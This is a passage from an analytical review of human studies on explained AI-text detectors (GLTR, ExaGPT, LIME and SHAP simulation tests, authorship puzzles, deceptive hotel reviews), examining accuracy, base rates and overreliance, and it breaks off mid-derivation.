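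The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in the "detection-rate of fake text", but the results section gives the same figures as accuracy over all the texts. These are different quantities. With base rate $b$, and with $s$ and $f$ now standing for the readers' own detection and false-positive rates,

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,b + (1-f)(1-b).$$

With three generated texts out of five, $b$ is 0.6, and very different readers could all score 72.3%:

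| Generated texts caught | Human texts wrongly called generated |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0% |
| 72% | 28% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 69% |

The reader in the top row never mistakes a real text for a fake, while the reader in the bottom row mistakes more than two in three. Gehrmann and colleagues don't report how often students who saw the colours took the real newspaper articles for fakes, so we can't tell which row is closest to the truth. More suspicion could explain part of the gain, since before the tutorial the students judged 56.0% of the texts to be real when only 40% were. It can't explain all of it, because calling every text fake would score 60%, and a higher score requires some ability to tell the texts apart.

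The figures for the first round are also hard to reconcile. Students believed 51.4% of the GPT-2 texts, 68.6% of the Heliograf texts and 56.0% of all texts. If every student judged all five texts, they must have recognised about 54% of the newspaper articles as real and been right about 47% of the texts overall, not the reported 54.2%. Missing answers might explain the difference. By either figure, unaided students did about as well as guessing.

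All the students saw the plain texts first, so the gain combines the effects of the colours, the tutorial and practice. Some of what they learned may not have required the colours. Gehrmann and colleagues write that the tool led students to think about features of generated text, such as repeated names. In one GPT-2 sample, a character is always "Pérez" and never "he", which a reader can notice without the colours. Comparison with a second group that took the tutorial and then judged five more plain texts would have shown how much the colours added.

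GLTR also shows evidence without giving a verdict that readers could accept or overrule, so researchers cannot compute rates of overreliance and underreliance. The nearest equivalent would be to test readers on texts whose colours mislead. Creo and Ranganath recall news reports from 2023 of detectors that flagged the US Constitution, and they suggest that a model may have memorised it. GLTR would presumably colour such a text mostly green. A study with several such passages could show whether readers notice when the colours have a cause other than machine authorship.

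The experiment also did not establish that students using the software did better than the software would have done alone. If the classifier's scores for human and generated texts followed normal curves with equal spread, its AUC of 0.87 would correspond to an accuracy of about 79% on equal numbers of each. The students' accuracy was 72.3%, so they may well have done worse than a program that counted the colours, though the comparison is rough because they read single paragraphs with a different mix of sources.

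### A system tested on the people who helped to design it

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection*, built a much more elaborate tool, for scientific abstracts. It runs four classifiers that use features such as word count, punctuation and the similarity between sentences. Three were each trained on the output of one generator (ChatGPT, GPT-3 or GPT-2), and the fourth was trained on the output of all three.

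The user first labels a batch of abstracts, ten by default, without seeing the four models' labels. Those labels then appear beside hers. For each abstract, bars show the SHAP value of each feature, and charts compare the abstract with 500 similar ones from the model's training data. For some features, she can also highlight the relevant words in the text. She then confirms or changes her labels and moves on to the next batch.

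Twelve researchers, each with at least three years' experience in data visualisation, classified abstracts under three conditions. In one they saw only the abstracts, in another only the outputs of the four models, and in the third the full system. The order of the conditions varied between researchers, and each condition had 60 abstracts.

| Full system compared with | Accuracy | Confidence | Speed |
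|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts only | 7% higher | 13% higher | 13% faster |
| Model outputs only | Significantly higher | 74% higher | Slower |

Ten of the twelve participants were more accurate with the full system than with the abstracts alone. If each participant had been equally likely to get better or worse, ten or more would have improved only about 2% of the time, so the system probably helped this group.

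The group was unusual, however, because the same twelve people had taken part in a four-month design study, in which they rated pairs of abstracts from the same collection and told the researchers what a detection tool should do. They knew the system before the experiment began and had reason to want it to succeed. Their results are a better estimate of what the tool can do for experts than of what it would do for an editor using it for the first time.

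The mix of texts makes the accuracy figure hard to interpret. Of the 60 abstracts in each condition, 45 were machine-generated, so a person who answered "machine" every time would have scored 75%. Weng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which could rise even if the tool made people more likely to accuse human authors. Suppose a reader without the tool correctly labels 36 of the 45 generated abstracts and 12 of the 15 human ones, or 48 out of 60. With the tool, she correctly labels 43 generated abstracts but only 9 human ones, or 52 out of 60. Her accuracy rises by nearly 7 percentage points, but her false accusations double from 3 to 6.

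If 100 of a school's 1,000 essays were AI-generated, the same change would lead her to catch about 96 of them instead of 80, but also to wrongly accuse 360 students instead of 180. Her accuracy would fall from 80% to 64%. There is no evidence that Weng and colleagues' participants behaved like this. The error rate on the 15 human abstracts would show whether they did, but the researchers don't report it.

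The study also did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group saw the abstracts and the four models' labels without the features or charts. Compared with the abstracts alone, the full system added four sets of labels, a ranking of the models, the feature charts and a button for applying one model's labels to a whole batch, and any of these could have produced the improvement. One participant praised the button because users "do not need to manually check each excerpt anymore", which suggests that some of the time saved came from reading less.

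The models-only condition doesn't fill this gap because it also removed the abstracts. Participants had nothing to check the labels against, and some told the researchers that they had followed the majority or chosen at random. The poor result is weak evidence against the detectors. In the researchers' tests, the classifier trained on text from all three generators was 85.6% accurate, while the others ranged from 69.2% to 79.4%. A participant who knew this and always copied the best model might have done well. Weng and colleagues did not compare the full system with that model alone, so it is unclear whether the experts improved on it.

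### Confidence and the search for agreement

Weng and colleagues measured "reliability" as average confidence. People rated their confidence from 1 to 7 once for every ten abstracts, giving six ratings per person in each condition. Ratings of whole batches, like an overall trust score, cannot show calibration. The 74% difference from the models-only condition is unsurprising, because participants in that condition could not read the abstracts they were judging.

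Higher confidence does not reliably indicate better judgement in this task. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair GPT-4o had written. Participants who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. This pattern largely disappeared among those who learned after each answer whether they had been right.

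In their interviews, Weng and colleagues also noticed that participants tended to look for explanations that supported their first judgement to "feel more confident", even when those features had barely affected the model's label. A reader can nearly always find a supporting feature in a display with dozens of them. The researchers warn that people who look for support in this way may ignore more important features.

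The system's design makes agreement still easier to find. It ranks the four models by how well they match the user:

$$\text{match} = (1-\omega)\,R_{\text{local}} + \omega\,R_{\text{global}},$$

where $R_{\text{local}}$ is the share of her labels in the current batch that a model agrees with, $R_{\text{global}}$ is the same share for all earlier batches, and $\omega$ is a weight that she can adjust. The model with the highest match goes to the top, and the system initially shows its explanations. The idea is that experts can usually recognise machine-written abstracts, so the model that agrees with them is probably the one that suits the texts at hand. The researchers add that good first impressions make experts more likely to trust a system later.

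Ranking models by their agreement with the user works if she is mostly right, or if her mistakes are unrelated to the models'. But if she labels seven of ten abstracts correctly, a model that is right about all ten agrees with her on only seven. A model that makes the same three mistakes as she does agrees with her on all ten, so it ranks first, and its SHAP bars give her reasons to believe all three mistakes. The better model's labels are still on the screen, but lower in the ranking. To help users calibrate their trust, a tool would do better to draw attention to the disagreements.

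### Whether the visible cues have lasted

Both experiments used generators that are now old. An explanation that helped a reader recognise GPT-2 text may be useless or misleading for current text. Weng and colleagues' tests of their classifiers show how quickly this can happen. Each row in the table gives one classifier's accuracy on abstracts from each generator.

| Learned from | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | GPT-2 |
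|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 95.3% | 89.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-3 | 78.3% | 97.5% | 44.3% |
| GPT-2 | 53.0% | 47.3% | 98.8% |
| All three | 81.6% | 90.8% | 86.5% |

The features that identified GPT-2 text almost perfectly did no better than chance on text from the other two models. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because GPT-2 received the first sentence of the original abstract and the newer models received its title. A SHAP bar could accurately reflect the GPT-2 classifier and still direct the user to a feature that would not help identify a ChatGPT abstract.

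Some cues may come from the prompt rather than the generator. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-3 for a "short abstract", and a participant in one of their two case studies concluded from the explanations that machine-written abstracts are shorter. Readers who learned this rule would do better in the experiment but worse on texts generated by a prompt that asked for 300 words.

GLTR's signal has weakened too. Creo and Ranganath tested a detector that uses the average logarithm of each word's rank, which is close to what GLTR's colours show. On 5,000 texts from ten public collections from 2023 to 2025, it reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with the 0.87 Gehrmann and colleagues reported for their colour bands in 2019. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 23.2% of the AI-generated ones, while Creo and Ranganath's own detector, TELL, caught 63.8%.

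AI text is still detectable, since Desai and colleagues measured a 97% catch rate for Pangram 4.1. But people may not be able to see a trace that software can measure. When Creo and Ranganath inspected some of TELL's errors by hand, they often couldn't find any specific sign of who had written the text. A detector that has to explain its results may have no readable reasons to give for such texts. Creo and Ranganath's main example of a useful reason is a contradiction about computer servers in a text by BLOOMZ, an older model, and stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes.

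Many people still classify texts poorly without help. Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 university lecturers about excerpts resembling German theses, in an experiment summarised in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-generated texts and 64% of the human ones. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that five experienced readers were highly accurate on articles where non-experts did no better than chance. Those articles therefore still contained cues that people could notice if they knew what to look for.

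Beginners often look for the wrong signs of AI text. Milička and colleagues' participants started with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable it would be. A good explanation might correct such ideas, but a detector that cites the stereotype would reinforce them. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), a study of language models as detectors, gives an example in its instructions to annotators. A model calls a paragraph machine-written because of its "highly structured argumentation" and impersonal tone, and annotators are told to mark this reason as inaccurate because people also write that way. The annotators rate the reasons but do not use them to classify texts, so their ratings do not show whether the reason would have misled a teacher.

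### Newer explained detectors and newer experiments

Developers of recent explained detectors have mostly used other language models to assess the explanations. Creo and Ranganath compared TELL's comments on 200 articles with those of Russell and colleagues' expert readers. Five language models judged which comment was better on qualities such as concreteness, plausibility and grounding in the text, and preferred TELL's in 72.3% of comparisons. TELL's comments were also longer, averaging 444 characters against 357, and part of its training had used a similar test, rewarding reasons that another language model found credible. Creo and Ranganath say they lacked the budget for human judges, and they acknowledge earlier research in which explanations anchored people to a system's wrong answers.

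*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower question, whether a detector's written explanations are faithful to its feature scores. The detector combines 22 features, scores them with a version of SHAP, and can use a language model to explain the result in plain words. The interface lists evidence for "AI" and for "human" separately, so that users can see whether a result depends on one fragile cue. Two language models judged 98.6% and 94.5% of the explanations faithful. They gave the same verdict 93.8% of the time, but two judges who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. After the usual correction for chance, very little agreement remained (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect).

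It is worth checking that explanations are faithful, but a faithful explanation of a wrong result may still persuade readers. The same detector wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts (5.3%), and its explanations could accurately describe what caused each error. Studies with people are needed to test whether readers would recognise these errors or be convinced by the explanations. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues state that their evaluation does not show that the interface improves users' judgements, and they leave user studies to future work.

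Two laboratory experiments from Japan did put people to work with an AI adviser, although they compared sources of advice and not kinds of explanation. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had students estimate how much of a news article was AI-generated. One of their measures of reliance was the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

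A student who first says 20%, hears 60% from the adviser and changes her answer to 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure suits detectors that report a percentage, but it doesn't show whether the advice improved her answer. If the right answer was 20%, the advice made her answer less accurate. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Fu and Hanaki found that students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students, and that reliance depended mainly on the source and quality of the advice. If students gave better advice more weight, they could recognise it to some extent.

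Fu and Hanaki's next experiment, *Paying AI to Detect AI* (2025), tested how much people would pay for help. Participants estimated how much of each article was AI-generated. The articles mixed human text with text by either GPT-2 or GPT-4o. Before revising their estimates, some participants could buy access to a detector based on ChatGPT, and others could pay to work with fellow participants. Each person named the most they would pay and bought the help at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher, so they had no reason to understate what the help was worth to them.

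People were less accurate on the GPT-4o articles, which supports the suspicion that results from the GPT-2 era overstate how accurate readers are now. They offered to pay more for the detector's help than for their peers' help, whichever model had written the text, but the detector's help was no better, and on GPT-4o articles it was worse. Fu and Hanaki call this over-reliance, but they compared what people would pay for a tool with how much it helped them. A person could overpay for a detector and still be good at ignoring its mistakes.

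Halfway through the experiment, Fu and Hanaki gave participants feedback on their performance, partly to see whether evidence that a tool was unreliable would reduce excessive trust in it. Participants instead became more likely to raise their bids for the detector.

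## Experiments in which people judge or predict the detector

People can do well at judging who wrote a text just by copying an accurate detector. Asking them whether the detector's result is correct comes closer to testing calibrated trust, if half the results they see are wrong. Someone who accepts every result or rejects every result then scores 50%. To score higher, people have to accept correct results more often than wrong ones.

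Most of the advantage comes from the equal mix of right and wrong results. With only two labels, "Is the label 'AI' correct?" has the same answer as "Did an AI write this?", so people could still ignore the detector's evidence and judge the text by themselves. But the equal mix makes accuracy more informative. If people accept a share $a$ of the right results and a share $w$ of the wrong ones, the formula for final accuracy now reduces to

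$$a - w = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

An accuracy of 60% means that people accepted right results 20 points more often than wrong ones.

### Judging results from similar passages

Koike and colleagues used this question to compare ExaGPT with three other detectors that show evidence. ExaGPT computes its score from matching passages, which it shows to users. It first uses BERT, an older language model, to turn every possible stretch of the text into a list of numbers. Stretches with similar wording or meaning get similar numbers. ExaGPT then looks for the closest matches in a store of 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts.

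Many of the possible stretches overlap, so ExaGPT has to choose which ones to show. It divides the text into $H$ separate stretches in the way that gives the highest average of

$$\alpha L + (1-\alpha) R,$$

where $L$ is a stretch's length, $R$ is its average similarity to its ten matches (both on a standardised scale) and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Long stretches give a reader more to compare, and a high $R$ means that the matches really do resemble the text. On screen, a stretch is blue if most of its matches came from a language model, red if most came from people and green if they are evenly split. Hovering over it brings up the matches with their similarity scores.

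The four evaluators were a master's student, a doctoral student and two researchers, all in language processing. Each judged 24 results from each detector, for a total of 96 judgements per detector. The results were spread evenly over four kinds of text and three generators, and half of them were wrong.

| Detector | Evidence | Correct judgements | Right results accepted minus wrong results accepted |
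|---|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | Similar passages of known origin | 61.5% | 23 points |
| LR-GLTR | Words coloured by predictability, as in GLTR | 57.3% | 15 points |
| DNA-GPT | Phrases shared with AI-written continuations of the text | 53.1% | 6 points |
| RoBERTa with SHAP | Words coloured by their influence on the score | 47.9% | −4 points |

These percentages correspond to 59, 55, 51 and 46 correct judgements out of 96, so ExaGPT's lead over LR-GLTR comes from four judgements. Its lead over RoBERTa with SHAP is 13.5 points. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

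$$\sqrt{\frac{0.615 \times 0.385}{96} + \frac{0.479 \times 0.521}{96}} \approx 0.071,$$

or 7.1 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, which runs from −0.4 to 27.5 points. Even the largest difference in the study is therefore compatible with no difference at all. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having only four judges, since another four people might respond to the displays quite differently.

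Koike and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separate figures for right and wrong results. The 23-point gap for ExaGPT could mean that people accepted 43 of the 48 right results and 32 of the 48 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 67%. It could equally mean that they accepted 24 of the right results and 13 of the wrong ones. Overreliance would then be only 27%, but people would have rejected half of the detector's correct results.

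The differences are also hard to attribute to the kind of evidence, because no group judged the results without evidence and each detector makes its own mistakes, some of which may be easier to spot than others. The RoBERTa detector ranked human and AI texts almost perfectly (its average AUC rounds to 1), but at the chosen threshold its average accuracy was only 66% to 75%, depending on the generator. If the errors that people saw came from this threshold, many of them may have been texts with sensible scores that fell on the wrong side of it. Coloured words explain a score but can't show that the threshold is in the wrong place. DNA-GPT's display reduced words to their stems, so readers had to work through phrases like "the possibl option".

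Koike and colleagues found a visible difference between ExaGPT's right and wrong results. In a comparison of 1,000 of each, stretches of at least ten tokens tended to have closer matches in the right results. A user could therefore treat poor matches in these long stretches as a warning. That seems to me the most promising idea in the paper, but the comparison looked at the detector's output and doesn't show whether the four judges noticed or used the cue.

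ExaGPT's performance also depends heavily on the texts in its store. With a store of Wikipedia articles, its AUC on GPT-4 text fell from 0.98 on other Wikipedia articles to 0.54 on WikiHow guides. A user might be able to tell from poor matches that the store doesn't suit her text. A study could test this by showing people results from a mismatched store.

### Predicting what the detector will say

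Another way to test understanding is to ask people what the detector will say about a text before they see its result. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran a test of this kind, known as forward simulation, with 36 computer science students. It had four phases:

1. Participants studied one set of texts with the detector's labels.
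2. They predicted the detector's labels for a second set.
3. They returned to the first set, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the labels for the second set again.

The study covered three detectors and three explanation methods, and each participant saw one combination. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words hidden, records the detector's score for each, and fits a simple formula to estimate which words mattered. SHAP estimates each word's average effect across many combinations of the other words. Anchor searches for an if-then rule based on a small group of words whose presence usually keeps the label the same when other words change.

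Each method had 12 participants, who made 18 predictions each in phase 2 and again in phase 4, or 216 per phase.

| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after | Change | p-value | Average usefulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +2.3 points | 0.551 | 2.9 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.5 points | 1.000 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −9.7 points | 0.006 | 3.4 |

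SHAP's users made five more correct predictions than before and Anchor's made one more, gains that could easily be due to chance. LIME's users made 21 fewer, although they rated its explanations the most useful. (The paper reports this as a fall of 13.12%, relative to the starting accuracy.) The mismatch was most striking for a detector OpenAI built for GPT-2 text. Participants who saw LIME explanations of it gave the highest ratings in the study, averaging 3.8, but their accuracy fell from 68% to 57%.

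The p-values were calculated as if the 216 predictions by 12 people were independent, so the evidence against LIME is weaker than a p-value of 0.006 implies. However, the results were in the same direction for all three detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the length of the explanations contributed, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word. People may more easily turn a short list into a confident but mistaken rule.

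The conditions otherwise favoured the explanations. The researchers matched each text in the second set with one in the first that had a similar explanation, so that participants could apply what they had learned, whereas teachers would rarely have such well-matched examples.

A larger study on a related task also found little benefit. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, 2023) put 241 people through the same four phases with a model that flags Amazon reviews unrelated to the product, in this case chocolate bars. One group saw lists of words common in chocolate-bar reviews, another saw the five most influential words according to SHAP, and a third saw reasons written by GPT-3, which had the review and the label but no access to the model.

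Accuracy changed by −3.4 points with the word lists (95% interval roughly −6.2 to −0.6), −0.5 with SHAP (−3.4 to 2.4) and +0.4 with GPT-3's reasons (−2.8 to 3.6). These intervals are estimated from the group sizes and the spread of scores, so any benefit in this task was probably smaller than four points. The group of 36 students was too small to establish that limit. When all the participants ranked the three kinds of explanation, they put the word lists slightly ahead of GPT-3's reasons, so the best-liked explanations again had the worst measured effect.

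Predicting a detector's label is a different skill from knowing when the label is wrong. Suppose a detector labels every text with a bulleted list as AI-generated. A teacher who has noticed this can predict its label for any such text, but to know which labels are wrong, she also has to know which of those texts people wrote. A teacher who knows that a detector is unreliable on poetry can distrust its results on poems without being able to predict them.

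In forward simulation, people can also score well while ignoring the detector. Two of Schoenegger and colleagues' three detectors were 99% and 92% accurate on the collection the texts came from, so anyone good at recognising AI text could predict their labels well by guessing the true author. The third, a reduced version of DetectGPT, was 74% accurate, so its labels differed from the true authors more often. All three explanation methods lowered people's accuracy in predicting its labels, from a combined 174 correct predictions out of 216 to 161, though none of the separate declines was statistically significant. The texts that a detector gets wrong would be the most informative, because a person who guesses the true author will predict the wrong label for them. The published results are broken down by detector and method, and don't show these texts separately.

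### What people liked

Two other papers on detectors that explain their results include human studies, but neither tested whether people could judge or predict those results. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a detector for chatbots that pose as customers. A service operator might read in its report that five of the six things a customer did in a message, such as stating the number of travellers, were typical of AI. Thirteen people compared these reports with plain lists of feature scores for four conversations and preferred the reports in 36 of 52 comparisons (69%).

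The paper concludes that its explanations "significantly improve user comprehension", but a preference for one format doesn't show that people understood it better. LIME's users in the forward simulation also rated their explanations highest. EMMM's detector scored about 0.98 out of 1 or better on both collections of conversations, so four randomly chosen samples probably contained no wrong result for anyone to notice.

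*IPAD* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that offers an unusual kind of evidence. One model guesses a prompt that could have produced the text, ChatGPT writes a new text from that prompt, and another model compares the two texts. If they are similar in the relevant ways, the detector labels the original as AI-generated. Users can read the guessed prompt and the new text.

Ten people tried IPAD on one human-written article and one AI-written article and compared it with three commercial detectors. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.4 for transparency and 4.1 for trust, and all ten gave it 5 for "debugging", or how easily they could check its decision. The study did not test whether they could check it correctly, and two articles would have been too few for such a test.

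Chen and colleagues' other tests suggest that checking is harder than it looks. A standard measure of similarity, used in place of their trained comparison model, correctly classified only 61% of human texts. ChatGPT, working from IPAD's evidence without special training, got 49% or 56% of texts right, depending on which evidence it received. Because the prompt comes from the original text, the new text will share its subject whoever wrote the original. A teacher who sees two essays making the same points might easily conclude that an AI wrote both.

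### Whether the highlighted words caused the result

LIME may have misled people partly because its highlights did not reflect what drove the detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, without participants. In their "pointing game", they shuffled sentences from human and AI texts and joined them into hybrid documents. If a detector labels a hybrid "AI", it presumably reacted to the AI sentences, so a faithful explanation should give its highest score to a word from one of them. Likewise, if the label is "human", the top word should come from a human sentence. SHAP's top word came from the correct type of sentence in 69% of hybrids, compared with 57% for random scores and 55% for LIME.

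For the GPT-2 detector, LIME pointed to the right kind of sentence 40% of the time, significantly less often than random scores did (48%). Participants had rated this pairing of detector and explanation method most useful. The test assumes that detectors respond to sentences one by one, but a detector might instead react to the abrupt jumps between them.

The other test hid words and checked whether the label changed. If the highlighted words caused a label, hiding them should change it more often than hiding random words. On texts the detectors had labelled correctly, hiding ten words lowered accuracy by 50 points for SHAP's top words, 47 for LIME's and 51 for random words. On texts they had labelled wrongly, hiding random words corrected 75% of the labels, compared with 62% for SHAP's top words and 57% for LIME's. Hiding Anchor's words corrected every wrong label but changed only 28% of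 the right ones.

These figures are discouraging for anyone hoping to find a detector's mistakes from its highlights, though there were only 105 wrong results to test. Hiding ten words also drastically changes a text of 50 to 150 words. Schoenegger and colleagues note that detectors may treat missing words as a sign in themselves. If so, it would matter little which words were hidden.

LIME's highlights were also unstable, because it hides words at random and can give a different explanation each time. Over five runs on the same text, agreement between its scores was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A teacher and a student who each opened a report on the same essay could see different words highlighted.

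A detector's result may also depend on formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that several collections used to train and test detectors contain an accidental clue. The human abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv kept their original line breaks, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the AI abstracts had none. A simple classifier using only four formatting features separated the two almost perfectly.

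To test whether public detectors use this clue, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave AI abstracts the line breaks, spacing, quotation marks and dashes of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they also gave the same abstracts formatting typical of AI texts. The paper's abstract reports that re-wrapping reversed 20–27% of the correct decisions of one detector, which was trained on ChatGPT answers. In the results section, the share reversed is 42–58% after subtracting the effect of the control, and 0.20–0.27 is the average drop in the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the AI abstracts. The effect is large by either measure, but the drop in score is safer because the higher percentages come only from the 32–44% of AI abstracts that the detector had originally caught.

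OpenAI's GPT-2 detector relied on formatting less, and the scores of a third detector, RADAR, did not drop on average. The first two appear to be the same detectors that Schoenegger and colleagues' participants tried to predict. Putting human abstracts into AI-style formatting changed at most 2% of correct decisions, so relying on formatting leads to missed AI texts much more than to false accusations.

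Word highlights would be a poor way to discover such a cause. If an explanation method hides words but leaves the line breaks in place, every copy it tests has the same breaks, so it cannot measure their effect. It will still highlight some words, because some will have at least a small influence. A teacher who sees "however" and "we argue" highlighted in an AI-written abstract labelled "human" may decide that the style sounds human, even though removing the line breaks would change the label.

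This may have affected the ExaGPT comparison. A quarter of Koike and colleagues' texts were arXiv abstracts from M4, one of the collections with the line-break clue. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a RoBERTa model on M4's arXiv abstracts, it classified similar abstracts almost perfectly but gave every text the same label on four collections without the clue. If Koike and colleagues' RoBERTa detector learned the same shortcut, its coloured words would have given people little help in judging its results on the arXiv abstracts.

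An explanation could show a formatting cause if the detector treated formatting as a named feature. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' detector uses named features, and their SHAP contributions added up to the detector's score with an average error of about three millionths. A display of such contributions could include a line like "line breaks: towards human". For other detectors, the software could re-wrap each text, run it again and tell the user if the label changed. A changed label would give the user a concrete reason to distrust that result, but the check would catch only causes that the developer had thought to test.

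## Reliance experiments on authorship and deceptive reviews

Most experiments on AI-text detectors don't record what people thought before they saw the detector's result, so they can't show whose mind it changed. Some studies of two related tasks do record this. In one task, people decide which of two authors wrote a passage, and in the other, whether a hotel review is genuine.

### Choosing between two authors

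Bao and colleagues gave each of 95 participants ten short puzzles. Each puzzle had a "mystery post" and one writing sample from each of two candidates, one of whom had written the post. All three passages came from the same document, so they shared a topic and participants could tell the authors apart only by style. Participants chose an author and named the stylistic features they had relied on. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. The AI was right on five of the ten puzzles.

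One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also saw written reasons, style rewrites or both. The written reasons described how the post's style resembled or differed from each candidate's sample, and the rewrites showed the post as each candidate might have written it. Suppose the post begins "gonna be a long one, sorry!!" (an invented example). A rewrite in the real author's style should barely change that, while one in the other candidate's style might turn it into "I apologise in advance for the length of this post." The reader can then look for the rewrite that changes the post less.

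The AI was less accurate when it had to explain its choice. On 60 test puzzles, the chosen model was right 92% of the time when the researchers just asked it for the author, 57% when it worked from its written reasons, and 67% when it also had the rewrites. They still had it explain its choices because this produced evidence they could show to people.

The paper reports percentages. The counts below are the whole numbers that reproduce them, with one group of 23 people and three of 24.

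| Shown with the AI's choice | AI right: switched from a wrong answer to the right one | AI wrong: kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 120 (10.8%) | 56 of 120 (46.7%) |
| Written reasons | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 59 of 120 (49.2%) |
| Rewrites | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 65 of 120 (54.2%) |
| Both | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 37 of 115 (32.2%) |

Bao and colleagues call these percentages relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. But they divide by all the puzzles on which the AI was right (for AI reliance) or wrong (for self-reliance), not just those where the person had first disagreed with it. If someone first answers three of the five "AI wrong" puzzles correctly and keeps two of those answers, her self-reliance is 67% (two of three) by the original definition and 40% (two of five) by theirs. Their figures are therefore not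 comparable with those of other studies, and depend partly on how well each group did before seeing any advice.

With this divisor, the last column is close to the share of "AI wrong" puzzles that people finally got right. The remainder is roughly the overreliance rate: 53% with no explanation, 51% with written reasons, 46% with rewrites and 68% with both. (It is slightly too high, because it includes anyone who dropped a wrong answer that the AI shared.)

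The harm from showing both explanations is the best-supported result. The 22-point difference in kept answers between the group shown only rewrites and the group shown both has a standard error of about 6 points if answers are independent, or about 8 if answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. When the AI was wrong, the group shown both also became significantly less accurate from its first answers to its final ones (p = 0.0003), a drop that low initial accuracy cannot explain.

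The paper also concludes that rewrites supported appropriate reliance, but this is less certain. Compared with the group that saw no explanation, people with rewrites made two more correct switches and kept nine more right answers, differences that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation improved accuracy overall. People who saw explanations did slightly better when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, and it was right on half the puzzles.

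### Why two explanations may do worse than one

The way Bao and colleagues chose the puzzles may partly explain this. They kept a puzzle only if the model reached the same answer from the written reasons as from the rewrites, so the two always agreed. The shared answer was wrong half the time in this study, yet someone who saw both could reasonably take them for two independent pieces of evidence. A detector that shows highlights, similar passages and a written reason for a single score could give the same false impression.

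People who saw both kinds of explanation may also have looked less closely at each. After each puzzle, participants said what had influenced their decision. The group with rewrites alone cited them 135 times over 240 puzzles, while the group with both cited them 91 times over 230. Written reasons were cited 162 times over 240 puzzles by the group that had only those, and 134 times over 230 by the group with both. The group with both also reported the largest drop in mental burden and time pressure, and Bao and colleagues suspect that its members took shortcuts. A single explanation left people slightly more discouraged, perhaps because it made them notice how ambiguous the evidence was.

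Persuasive wording is a less likely cause, because written reasons alone did not make people accept more wrong answers. Confidence did rise most in the two groups that saw written reasons, but it rose in every group, whether or not the AI was right. The study tested none of these possibilities directly. A future study could do so by including puzzles on which the rewrites and the written reasons point to different authors.

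Users' preferences may not be a reliable guide to how much a detector should show. Participants who had mostly followed wrong advice were keen on almost every extra aid the researchers listed, including highlighted keywords, a similar post and a heatmap. Those who had mostly followed correct advice wanted a similar post most and highlighted keywords least.

### Deceptive hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), an older experiment with a much more capable classifier, popularized the hotel-review task. It used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 fake ones written by paid crowd workers. The classifier relied on simple word counts and correctly labeled about 87% of the 320 reviews set aside for testing. Each condition had 80 crowd workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

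| What people saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The machine's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without showing a label helped participants only slightly, and Lai and Tan doubt that the highlights themselves caused the improvement. Participants first saw three practice reviews, one of which had many uses of "my" highlighted. One participant then looked for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's". The benefit might have disappeared without that practice review.

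Lai and Tan also found that people accepted the machine's correct labels more often than its incorrect ones in all five conditions where they compared the rates. They concluded that people can "somewhat" tell when the machine is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argued from the same results that the aids did not calibrate trust, because acceptance rose for both correct and incorrect labels. They attributed the gain in accuracy to the machine's large advantage.

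Both descriptions can be true because Lai and Tan compared how often people accepted right and wrong labels within each condition, while Zhang and colleagues compared the conditions with one another. Neither comparison tests whether an explanation widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels.

Lai and Tan's figures allow a rough check for the heatmap. They chart the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels without printing the numbers, but they do say that people with the heatmap accepted 78.7% of all labels. If $p$ is the machine's accuracy and $w$ the share of its wrong labels that people accept, then

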